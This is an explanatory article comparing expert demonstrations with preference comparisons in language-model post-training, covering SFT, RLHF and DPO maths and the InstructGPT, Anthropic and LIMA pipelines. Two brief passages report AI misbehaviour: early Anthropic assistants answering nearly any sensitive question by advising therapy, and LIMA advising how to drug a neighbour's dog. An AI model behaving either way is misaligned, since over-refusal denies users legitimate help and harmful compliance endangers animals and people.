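# When expert-written demonstrations remain necessary alongside preference comparisons in post-training

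## What does a written answer teach a model that a comparison does not?

A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text. The resulting base model can continue text, but it does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with the same question about Germany, because quiz questions often come in lists. This example comes from the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook on training models with human feedback. Post-training is everything done after pretraining to turn a base model into a usable assistant.

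People contribute to post-training mainly by writing answers for the model to imitate, called demonstrations, or by choosing between answers a model has produced, which gives preference comparisons. Most recipes since OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 use demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, and many now add reinforcement learning against automatic checks such as unit tests. Comparisons are usually cheaper, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

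An AI developer might hire a commercial lawyer to produce training data. The prompt contains a clause from a supply contract and an instruction to redraft it so that it caps the supplier's liability at the fees of the previous twelve months, with an exception for personal injury. If her job is to write, she drafts the clause herself, and the prompt and her clause together become one demonstration. If her job is to compare, she sees two clauses that the model has drafted and marks which is better. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no tie. Anthropic used the eight-point kind in early work, then reduced each mark to a win or loss for training.

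An expert comparing two clauses does not have to repair either one, and neither has to be right. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the better of the two shown, and a model can still learn from the choice.

### How each kind of data enters training

Training on demonstrations goes by the name supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For a prompt x and a written answer y, it lowers this quantity, the loss:

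> L_SFT = −log p(y | x) = −[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + … ]

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model produces the whole answer y given the prompt x, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the answer's tokens. The logarithm turns a product of token probabilities into a sum, so a clause of 200 tokens trains the model on 200 predictions, each of the next token given the text before it. Pretraining uses the same loss, except that when training on demonstrations, developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to draft clauses rather than requests for clauses.

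Comparisons need a detour, because a win is not a text to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with an extra output layer that gives any answer a single score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired contests, links scores to choices:

> P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

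Equal scores mean a coin toss, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2.2 means 90%. With y_w for the answer that won and y_l for the one that lost, the loss is

> L_RM = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

which falls as the winner's score pulls ahead. Only the difference enters. Add 100 to every score and nothing changes, so the scale has no point on it that means "fit to sign".

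The developer then trains the language model to score well, with a brake:

> maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( p ‖ p_ref )

The first term is the average score over answers that the model itself generates. In the second, p_ref is the reference model, normally the model as it stood after SFT. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p / p_ref) over the generated answers, and it is zero when the two models agree. The number β sets the price of departing. Rafailov and colleagues give reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without the brake the model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The objective has an exact solution:

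> p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. An answer whose old probability is zero therefore still has zero probability, however high its reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, runs this backwards. Solve the last equation for r, and the reward becomes β log(p / p_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put that into the Bradley–Terry loss and the prompt term cancels, since both answers share the prompt:

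> L_DPO = −log σ( β log[ p(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log[ p(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x) ] )

The first logarithm measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the reference model, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. Each training step pushes the first up and the second down, with the strongest push on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. But its loss depends on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops faster.

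### A worked example

Suppose the model only ever produces three clauses for the lawyer's prompt. Clause A caps all liability, including liability for personal injury. Clause B exempts personal injury but bases the cap on fees over the whole contract instead of the last twelve months. Clause C is correct.

| Clause | At the start | After comparisons of A with B only (β = 1) | If C's reward exceeds the others' by 6.55β |
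|---|---|---|---|
| A: no exception | 0.70 | 0.206 | 0.412 |
| B: wrong period | 0.299 | 0.793 | 0.176 |
| C: correct | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.412 |

The chance that at least one of two randomly drawn clauses is C is 1 − 0.999², or about 0.002. In 1,000 pairs, roughly 2 contain C, the right answer, while 419 compare A with B and 579 show the same clause twice. A lawyer who looks at five pairs for this prompt has a one-in-a-hundred chance of seeing C.

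She compares only A and B. Suppose she prefers B nine times in ten because a missing injury exception is the more serious fault. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B's reward is then ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than A's. If the reward model, which has no data on C, happens to give C the same score as A, the exact solution at β = 1 gives the probabilities in the table's second column. The comparisons correctly raise B relative to A, but they also make the right answer, C, about a third as likely as before.

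That somewhat understates what reward models can do, because they generalise across prompts. A reward model that has learned from other prompts that lawyers like injury exceptions and correct periods might score C highly the first time it sees it. For C to become as likely as A, the factor exp((r(C) − r(A)) / β) must equal 0.70/0.001 = 700, so the reward gap must be β ln 700, or about 6.55β. That gap corresponds to lawyers preferring C to A 700 times out of 701 at β = 1, but only 66% of the time at β = 0.1.

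The formula gives an easy target when β is small, but it only describes where training ends if it finds the optimum. Reinforcement learning has to sample C before it can reward it, which takes 1,000 draws on average. DPO avoids the sampling but still needs a pair that contains C. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) lowered β when they ran DPO directly on a base model without SFT first, and scores on grade-school mathematics improved only slightly.

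Now suppose the lawyer writes C. In the simplest version of the model, three adjustable numbers determine the three probabilities through a softmax function. One step of SFT on her clause pushes C's number up with a strength of 1 − 0.001 = 0.999. Policy-gradient training, the standard kind of reinforcement learning here, pushes it up with an average strength of 0.001 × 0.999 when C earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The push from the written answer is a thousand times stronger because C's starting probability is one in a thousand.

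DPO is a third case. Given a pair in which C beats A, its first update pushes toward C with a strength of β/2, however rare C is. A comparison can therefore teach the right answer, provided somebody has put that answer in the pair. The developer can pair a lawyer's C with the model's own A, but the lawyer still has to write C.

Counting bits makes the same point more loosely. SFT computes a loss on every token, whereas reinforcement learning gets a single number, often just success or failure, at the end of an answer that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, starts from that puzzle, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used post-training library, estimates that reinforcement learning yields roughly one bit per attempt. A choice between two answers also carries at most one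 bit, while singling out an answer with a probability of 0.001 takes about ten. The count somewhat overstates the advantage of demonstrations, because many of the bits in a clause written by a lawyer encode details such as punctuation.

### Coverage

The outcome in the example depends on C's starting probability. The general term is coverage, the degree to which the starting model already gives good answers a non-negligible probability. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the average over prompts of 1 / p(best answers | x). This is the expected number of samples needed to get a best answer, so a smaller value means better coverage. In the example it is 1,000.

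Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define coverage more finely. They fix a target distribution (here, what the lawyer would write) and a number N, then measure the share of the target's answers that the model underweights by a factor of N or more. If the lawyer always writes C, the share is 100% for every N up to 1,000 and zero for any larger N. They prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

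Their main theorem is that next-token training tends to produce good coverage of whatever distribution the training answers came from. With some caveats, this applies to SFT as well as pretraining, but the training answers must include good ones. *TailSFT* (2026) accordingly treats coverage as a property of the SFT model from which reinforcement learning starts. On this account, demonstrations are worth paying for because they make good answers common enough to turn up in the later stages.

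Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, ran something close to the three-clause example on real models. An output scored 1 if it contained one exact film quotation and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for rambling. A program assigned the scores, so this doesn't test human comparisons, but the same limit applies because a score can only act on what the model samples. They trained several of Alibaba's open Qwen models this way, both directly and after a round of SFT in which a fifth of the examples contained the quotation.

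| Model | Before RL | After RL | With SFT, before RL | With SFT, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

Models that produced the quotation 3.5% of the time at the start could learn it, but a starting rate of 0.5% was usually too low. The largest of the four models never produced the quotation in 10,000 tries, and it learned nothing until it had seen the quotation written out.

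*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that fits these numbers, which is that reinforcement learning mainly raises the probability of successful behaviour already latent in the base model, and that base models often catch up with trained ones if they get enough attempts. Clay and colleagues think this view goes too far. On one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, an all-or-nothing reward raised a model's accuracy from 3.92% to 10.2%, while a reward that also credited five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. They conclude that a dense enough reward can teach behaviour that the base model has almost no chance of producing.

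The result is striking, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion, because four percent is not a vanishingly small rate. When the researchers first trained the model away from the right answer, until its success rate was 0.00%, the dense reward left that rate at 0.00%, although the model's partial credit rose. Graded rewards seem to reduce the coverage that training needs, but not to zero. This dense reward also required someone to know the five intermediate results, which amounts to writing a small rubric for a single problem.

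Theory supports this, at least in the worst case. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that any method that learns only from final outcomes may need exponentially many reward checks to improve much on the base model. Huang and colleagues add that coverage can deteriorate during training. They construct a case in which the base model gives a best answer at least one time in six, yet plain policy-gradient training drives that probability close to zero while the average reward keeps rising. Penalizing departures from the base model does not prevent this, but periodically resetting the penalty's reference to the current model helps. The constructed case does not predict what will happen in an ordinary training run, but it shows that good coverage at the start is not always enough.

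### What a demonstration leaves out

If the correct clause instead starts with a probability of 0.299, about half of all sampled pairs contain it, and a reward lead of 0.85β makes it as likely as a wrong answer that starts at 0.70. A few comparisons are then enough, and paying a lawyer to draft the clause from scratch would be wasteful.

Demonstrations also leave out some information, no matter how many are collected. Her clause, for example, contains no information about errors. In the three-number model, SFT on C pushes A and B down with strengths equal to their current probabilities, 0.70 and 0.299, so it pushes the more common mistake down harder regardless of which is worse. The comparison of A with B showed which one is worse.

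The loss also treats every token the expert typed as equally right, but the tokens the model found less probable have more effect on training. The word "twelve" is central to the commercial deal, but the model may well have given it a high probability based on the prompt, in which case it contributes almost nothing. If she likes to write "howsoever arising", which the model would have found less probable, training pushes the model firmly towards her mannerism.

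SFT also has a ceiling, because it fits the distribution of its writers, mistakes included. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population holds. A developer may want the model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half its answers. Similarly, high-quality code may be rare in the training data, but it is the kind the developer wants the model to write. Suppose the lawyer would never have thought of a clause D that is shorter than C and harder to dispute. Training on C makes D less likely, along with everything else that is not C. Yet if she saw D on her screen, she might recognise it at once. Comparisons can therefore train a model to give better answers than its writers would have written, but only if the model sometimes produces those answers, which again depends on coverage.

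### Writing, editing, selecting

Much of a lawyer's work is fixing other people's drafts, rather than writing from scratch or choosing between drafts. If she takes clause A, inserts the injury exception and leaves the rest alone, her edit can be used in training twice. The corrected clause is a demonstration, and pairing it with the original gives a comparison in which the two clauses differ only in the exception. An editor can produce C without waiting for the model to sample it, so editing shares writing's advantage in coverage. But an editor mostly keeps the structure she was given, so if that structure is wrong, her version may be tidier without correcting it.

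Selection, which includes comparing, ranking, rating, and keeping the best of many samples, can produce data in the same format as demonstrations written by experts, such as clauses drafted by lawyers. When no SFT model is available, for example, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training on the preferred answers with the ordinary SFT loss to obtain a reference model. But selection can only keep what some model or person has already produced. Another model can also write demonstrations, a practice called distillation. Whether training requires demonstrations, how many it requires, and whether a human expert has to write them are therefore separate questions.

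Comparisons can also go out of date faster than written answers. Practitioners generally want comparisons between answers from the model they are training, or a close relative, though Lambert concedes that the need for this "is not well documented". As the model changes, old comparisons cover answers it no longer gives. Written answers don't have this restriction, because SFT applies them directly to a base model and does not need contrasting pairs.

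An expert here is a person skilled enough at the task to produce the right answer unaided. For the liability clause that is a commercial lawyer, and for a polite email it is nearly anyone. In the theoretical literature an expert can also be a machine, and Chen and colleagues use "expert distillation" for learning from a teacher network. Recognising a right answer is a different skill from producing one, and often a more common one. A trainee might spot the missing exception in A without being able to draft C. But an annotator who cannot tell B from C will choose at random when shown the rare pair that contains the right answer, and the reward model will learn to score the two the same.

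## Why did the first preference-trained assistants begin with written answers?

OpenAI and Anthropic built the two assistants described here in 2021 and 2022, and both companies have changed their methods since. The comparison is still useful because OpenAI commissioned thousands of written answers for its assistant, while Anthropic, as far as its papers show, commissioned none for training and still got a working assistant.

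*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3, a base model with up to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI followed a method from earlier work on summarization and on continuing text in a chosen style, so it probably started with demonstrations partly out of habit. But the demonstrations also solved problems with the base model.

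### The people and the prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI as labelers. It checked whether candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked outputs the way its researchers did. It also graded answers they wrote to delicate prompts and asked which topics or cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech about. It did not test them on law, medicine or programming, so the screening did not show that they could draft a liability clause, for example.

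OpenAI needed instructions before labelers could write answers to them. Customers of the raw GPT-3 rarely sent instructions, because they had learned to type text whose natural continuation was what they wanted. One illustrative prompt is a list headed "Baby name ideas for a boy" with two names filled in and the third line left blank. So the labelers wrote the first instructions themselves. Some were arbitrary tasks, some came with several example queries and responses, and some were based on uses that customers had described when they applied for access. OpenAI trained an early model on part of the resulting demonstrations and put it on its Playground, a web page for trying out models. The instructions that customers typed into that model became most of the prompts for the later stages.

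| Stage | Training prompts | From labelers | From customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Rankings | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | An ordering of 4 to 9 outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The first row overstates how much people wrote. When a labeler supplied an instruction with several worked examples, OpenAI built several training items from it by sampling different sets of the examples. The answers were also short, with a median length of 18 tokens for labelers' own prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. All the demonstrations, including those held back for validation, total about 620,000 tokens.

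### Training, and a loss that OpenAI ignored

OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. The model was already overfitting after the first epoch, as measured by its loss on held-out demonstrations, and training would normally stop there. But more epochs improved the outputs' scores from the reward model and their ratings from labelers, so OpenAI kept training and picked its final SFT model by reward-model score.

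A plausible explanation is that the loss and the ratings measure different things. The held-out loss depends on the probability of the exact words a labeler typed, so it rises sharply when a model puts too much probability on one phrasing, even a good one. Labelers who rate an output never see those probabilities. If this is right, the demonstrations mattered much more for getting the model to answer at all than for their wording. The stages were also less separate than the usual diagram suggests, since scores from a reward model trained on rankings determined which SFT model was kept.

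Labelers ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt and at least 199,000 pairs overall. They agreed with one another on about 73% of judgments. OpenAI used a reward model with only 6 billion parameters, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable. It then ran reinforcement learning on the customers' prompts with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm. For the version it named InstructGPT, OpenAI also mixed in updates on pretraining text, to limit how much reinforcement learning lowered scores on public benchmarks.

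### What the demonstrations were for

The most important use of written answers was to get the model to produce outputs worth ranking. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* includes a request, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. Raw GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments. Given some code and a question about the purpose of one list in it, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and picked none. A labeler could rank continuations like these, but the model would mostly learn which failure people mind least. Most of the outputs that labelers actually ranked came from models fine-tuned on written answers, and some came from models that had already been through reinforcement learning.

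The next two stages also used the SFT model. According to the main text of the paper, OpenAI built the reward model from it. OpenAI then started reinforcement learning from the SFT model and used it as the reference in the KL penalty.

Finally, OpenAI used the demonstrations to set the zero point of the reward scale. Comparisons leave that point undefined, so before reinforcement learning OpenAI shifted all the scores to make the labelers' demonstrations average 0. A positive score then meant that the reward model rated an output above the average demonstration. The shift was a convenience, because adding a constant to every reward does not change which model is optimal.

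### How much each stage bought

Labelers compared the models' outputs on prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. One model was GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, a prefix that gets it to follow instructions. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for their best prefixes, and OpenAI used the one with the highest reward model score. Two other models were versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned, one on FLAN and the other on T0, which are public collections of language-processing tasks rephrased as instructions. OpenAI used about a million examples for each.

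| Comparison | How often labelers preferred the first |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT against raw GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71 ± 4% |
| InstructGPT against the SFT model | 73.4 ± 2% |
| FLAN model against the SFT model | 29.8 ± 2% |
| T0 model against the SFT model | 26.8 ± 2% |
| InstructGPT against the FLAN model | 78 ± 4% |

The win rates in the second and third rows look swapped. Ouyang and colleagues rank prompted GPT-3 below the SFT model, so InstructGPT should beat prompted GPT-3 more often than it beats the SFT model, not slightly less often. The error ranges overlap, which may fully explain the discrepancy. But two win rates like these also don't reliably predict a third. The SFT model beat the FLAN model about 70% of the time and InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73% of the time. From these rates, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that InstructGPT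 would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, whereas Ouyang and colleagues measured 78%.

A third model, FLAN, allows a rough estimate of the gap between prompting and SFT. It scored about the same as prompted GPT-3 on a seven-point quality scale. If the two were equal, labelers would have preferred the SFT model to prompted GPT-3 about 70% of the time, which would make the step from prompting to demonstrations nearly as large as the step from demonstrations to RLHF. This indirect estimate could easily be off by several percentage points, but the demonstrations clearly improved the responses more than an hour of prompt-writing did.

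The million existing examples in FLAN and T0 produced worse results than 13,000 commissioned ones, so quantity alone doesn't explain the value of demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public datasets favor tasks with answers that are easy to check automatically, such as classification and question answering. These tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Much of the value of the answers OpenAI paid for was therefore that they addressed the kinds of requests customers made.

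Raters also preferred raw GPT-3's answer to InstructGPT's in 15% of comparisons, and prompted GPT-3's in 29%. Some of those preferences must reflect poor answers from InstructGPT, but GPT-3 still produced acceptable answers far more often than the one in a thousand of the worked example. The base model had decent coverage of everyday requests before anyone wrote a demonstration, which suggests that a cheaper way to start might have worked.

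### Anthropic's fourteen conversations

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described how Anthropic trained models of up to 52 billion parameters. They wrote that OpenAI had included a supervised stage when training InstructGPT, whereas their own finetuning "occurs purely through RL", except for a step called context distillation, which they considered much closer to prompting.

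The exception also used human writing. Its method comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). Two of these researchers wrote a prompt of 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They wrote it ad hoc, before they had built any evaluations to tune it on. The conversations differ from other demonstrations only in how they entered training. Anthropic needed very few of them, and the prompt is around a hundredth of the length of OpenAI's demonstrations.

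Given such a prompt, a large base model continues it by behaving like the assistant. But the prompt must be included every time, and it took up most of the models' 8,192-token context window (GPT-3's 2,048-token window could not have held it). Fine-tuning on 14 conversations risks overfitting, and it also has a different effect from prompting. In an example from Askell and colleagues, a model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on that list learns that such lists are common and does not start with 64.

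Context distillation trains the model to behave without the prompt as it would have behaved with it. The loss is

> L = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is some other text, p₀ is the original model and p is the model in training. Anthropic put the prompt in front of a passage of text and had the 52-billion-parameter model predict each next token of the passage, recording the 50 likeliest candidates and their probabilities. Then it gave the passage without the prompt to the model in training and adjusted that model until its predictions matched the recorded ones. This went on for 350 million tokens.

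Half of the passages were ordinary pretraining text. The other half came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with a top-rated answer in the assistant's place. People had written these answers too, but the answers only supplied the text leading up to each prediction. The training target was the prompted model's full probability distribution over the next token, whereas SFT would have used the next token of the human answer.

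The result did slightly worse than the prompted model, which contractors preferred about 53% of the time. A prompt with a single conversation did almost as well as the full one, winning 44% of its comparisons at 13 billion parameters and 47% at 52 billion. This is weak evidence that the prompt mostly indicated what kind of document the model was in, since the same contractors barely distinguished the 13-billion-parameter model from the one four times its size. Askell and colleagues left a completely unprompted model out of these comparisons because it would have been very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or stop at the end of its turn. OpenAI had run into the same problem with raw GPT-3.

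### Comparisons from a distilled start

When Bai and colleagues began their project, crowdworkers had access only to the distilled 52-billion-parameter model. They chatted with it and picked one of two responses at each turn, which produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from attempts to provoke harmful answers. Later comparisons came from better models. Workers first saw responses selected as the best of, usually, 16 samples, and then responses from RLHF models that Anthropic retrained roughly every week.

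Each use that OpenAI had for its demonstrations either had a substitute in this pipeline or turned out to be dispensable:

| Use in InstructGPT | What Anthropic had instead |
|---|---|
| Outputs worth ranking | The distilled model, then its own successors |
| Start of the reward model | A pretrained model, trained further on public votes and edits from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia |
| Start of reinforcement learning | The distilled model |
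| Reference for the KL penalty | The distilled model, with a penalty so small that it "might actually be wholly unnecessary" |
| Zero of the reward scale | None; the raw score served as the reward |

The penalty was 0.001 times the KL divergence, which was typically below 100, so it usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. A 0.1-point difference in reward corresponds to one answer being preferred about 52.5% of the time instead of 50%.

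Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the user's side of every conversation, and Anthropic selected them for the quality of that writing instead of checking which answers they preferred. It also hired professional writers to compose model conversations, including the answers, and used these as a test. Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's answers to the writers' answers about 56% of the time. Bai and colleagues rightly urge caution about this result, because many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions" and the crowdworkers did little fact-checking, often preferring responses that contained dead links. But on easy requests, at least, a model had little left to gain by imitating writers like these. A year later, when Meta built Llama 2, it shifted its effort from writing answers towards comparing them.

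The 14 conversations contained no example of an assistant declining a harmful request. In the comparisons, workers trying to provoke the model picked the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from there, so after the first turn the data contained examples of what to avoid but hardly any of good replies. Early versions of the assistant responded to almost any sensitive question by advising the user to seek therapy. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would explain the problem with a request and perhaps talk the person out of it, and they planned to ask workers to choose the best response instead of the worst. That could work if the model sometimes produced such replies, but writing a few dozen of them would have been more direct.

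### What the two starts have in common

Nobody compared the two assistants under controlled conditions, and they differ in base model, workers and instructions, so the contrast cannot settle which start is better. In OpenAI's own results, demonstrations were a better starting point than a prompt, but those results don't show how much of that lead would have remained after RLHF. Experiments that skip SFT on the same base model are a better test.

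Anthropic's assistant shows that, even in 2022, preference training didn't require a large set of commissioned answers, though it did require a competent starting model. Bai and colleagues name only feedback collection, preference modeling and RLHF as essential steps, which understates the importance of their own first step. All 86,000 of their initial comparisons were between outputs of a model that already behaved like an assistant because two researchers had written out what an assistant sounds like. Commissioned demonstrations are one way to get a model to that point, and OpenAI's evidence suggests they are a good one.

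Prompting also required a capable base model. On Python tasks, Anthropic's prompt improved the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models but made smaller ones worse, apparently by confusing them. In context distillation, the smaller models learned from the largest model's predictions, so they too depended on its ability. Askell and colleagues worried that a prompt may only get a model to imitate a blend of its training text. That was enough for chat about everyday subjects, but it might not be for the liability clause. A prompt might raise the correct version from one sample in a thousand to one in ten, or it might make the assistant very polite without getting it to include the injury exception.

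## How far can a thousand curated examples go?

A year after InstructGPT, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), a team mostly from Meta, tried to build an assistant with far fewer written answers. In *LIMA*, they fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, on 1,000 demonstrations using the ordinary SFT loss, with no comparisons or reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers often liked the resulting model's answers as much as those of commercial assistants, and researchers have since argued about what that proves.

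### Who wrote the thousand answers

| Source | Examples | Average answer (tokens) | How the answers got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | Users' votes, then automatic filters |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 | The same |
| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 | 1,811 | Random draw from moderated articles |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 274 | Picked by hand from the most upvoted posts |
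| Super-Natural Instructions, a public task collection | 50 | 92 | One random example per chosen task, some lightly edited |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 | Written for the purpose |

LIMA's researchers wrote a fifth of its answers but, going by average lengths, only about a tenth of the answer text. More than half of the text came from wikiHow. The full set had roughly 750,000 tokens, compared with about 620,000 in OpenAI's demonstrations for InstructGPT. The comparison is rough because the two models split text into tokens differently, but LIMA clearly used at least as much text, in fewer and much longer answers.

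Zhou and colleagues took high-scoring questions from Stack Exchange and kept the top answer to each if its score was at least 10. They then removed answers that were very short or very long, used "I" or "my", or referred to other answers. The 400 remaining answers had at least 4,000 upvotes in total. So people had already judged much of LIMA's training set against alternatives, even though its training loss did not compare preferred answers with rejected ones.

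The researchers wrote as non-specialists. They took prompts from their own interests and their friends', such as an invitation to a book club or advice for a first academic conference, and answered in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question first. But some of the forum answers needed expertise. One explains the difference between a minimum and an infimum, which takes some knowledge of mathematical analysis. LIMA shows that a developer can sometimes use good answers experts have already written for free instead of commissioning new ones. That is less likely to help with the liability clause, since commercial lawyers don't usually post their drafting online for others to vote on.

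As with InstructGPT, the model's answers kept improving while its loss on held-out answers rose, so the team chose a checkpoint by hand, using 50 development prompts.

### What the crowdworkers preferred

The test had 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 from a second group of researchers. That group was supposed to work separately from the one that wrote the training prompts, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge significant contact between them. Each model answered each prompt once. Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answer with another model's and said which was significantly better, or that neither was.

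*LIMA* compared its model with Alpaca 65B, the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, and with four commercial systems as they stood in April 2023. OpenAI had trained one of the four, DaVinci003, with RLHF. The abstract reports that the LIMA model's answers were judged equal to or preferred over GPT-4's in 43% of cases, those of Google's Bard in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%.

A critical blog post, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, objects to adding the ties to LIMA's wins. Its footnote gives the separate shares, from which the last column follows:

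| LIMA against | LIMA better | Neither | Rival better | LIMA's share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 67% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 56% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 44% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 24% |

The objection is fair. By the same count, GPT-4's responses were equal or preferred to LIMA's 82% of the time. LIMA's win over DaVinci003 is also less certain than it looks. LIMA was preferred on about 132 prompts and DaVinci003 on about 105, and two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 8% of the time.

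The comparison with Alpaca is the most informative, because both models started from the same base. LIMA was trained on a fiftieth as many examples but won about twice as often as it lost. Length may explain some of that margin, since LIMA's training answers are much longer than Alpaca's and raters tend to like long answers.

Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. Of these, 44 met the requirements of the prompt, including 25 they rated excellent. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, 16 answers met the requirements, so the model wasn't just copying familiar formats.

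LIMA was weaker on safety. Its training set included 13 prompts with some degree of malice or toxicity, paired with answers that fully or partly refused and explained why. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and began explaining the dose. The critic points out that the team didn't run this test on any other model and had written most of the prompts themselves, so it's hard to say whether 80% was good for 2023.

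The critic's other main complaint is that LIMA was not tested on any standard benchmarks. Commenters on the post replied that human evaluation is often better than benchmarks, which can leak into training data, and that post-training barely changes scores on tests of general knowledge. The second reply is reasonable, but it doesn't excuse leaving out tests of mathematics or programming, where a confident, well-organized answer can be wrong. Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) filled part of this gap in *LIMIT*, finding that 1,000 to 6,000 examples were enough for good performance both on traditional benchmarks and when another model graded the answers.

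### More of the same, or something missing

To find out what made the small set work, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different collections and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples each, the model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher than the one trained on unfiltered answers. Training on Stack Exchange also gave better results than training on wikiHow, where the answers are good but nearly every prompt is a "how to" question. Using up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples made no difference.

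The quality filter removed short answers and chatty ones, so it partly selected for length and tone. The grading scale could hardly have detected a gain in ability, because ChatGPT was told to reserve the top grade for answers with headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and none of the six grade descriptions mentioned correctness. The flat line therefore shows that extra examples stopped raising ChatGPT's helpfulness grades, but the model might still have been getting more answers right.

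Small additions did help when they supplied something the set lacked. The original 1,000 examples contained no conversations longer than one exchange, and LIMA lost track of the conversation within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test chats. Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues, 10 they wrote themselves and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and retrained from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The change was large, although the test covered only ten chats. In another trial, adding six examples with prescribed layouts visibly improved the model's answers to requests for a set structure, including a request for a marketing plan, even though none of the examples was a marketing plan.

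### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain why so little data sufficed. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that post-training teaches the model which of the formats in its pretraining text to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to tune it.

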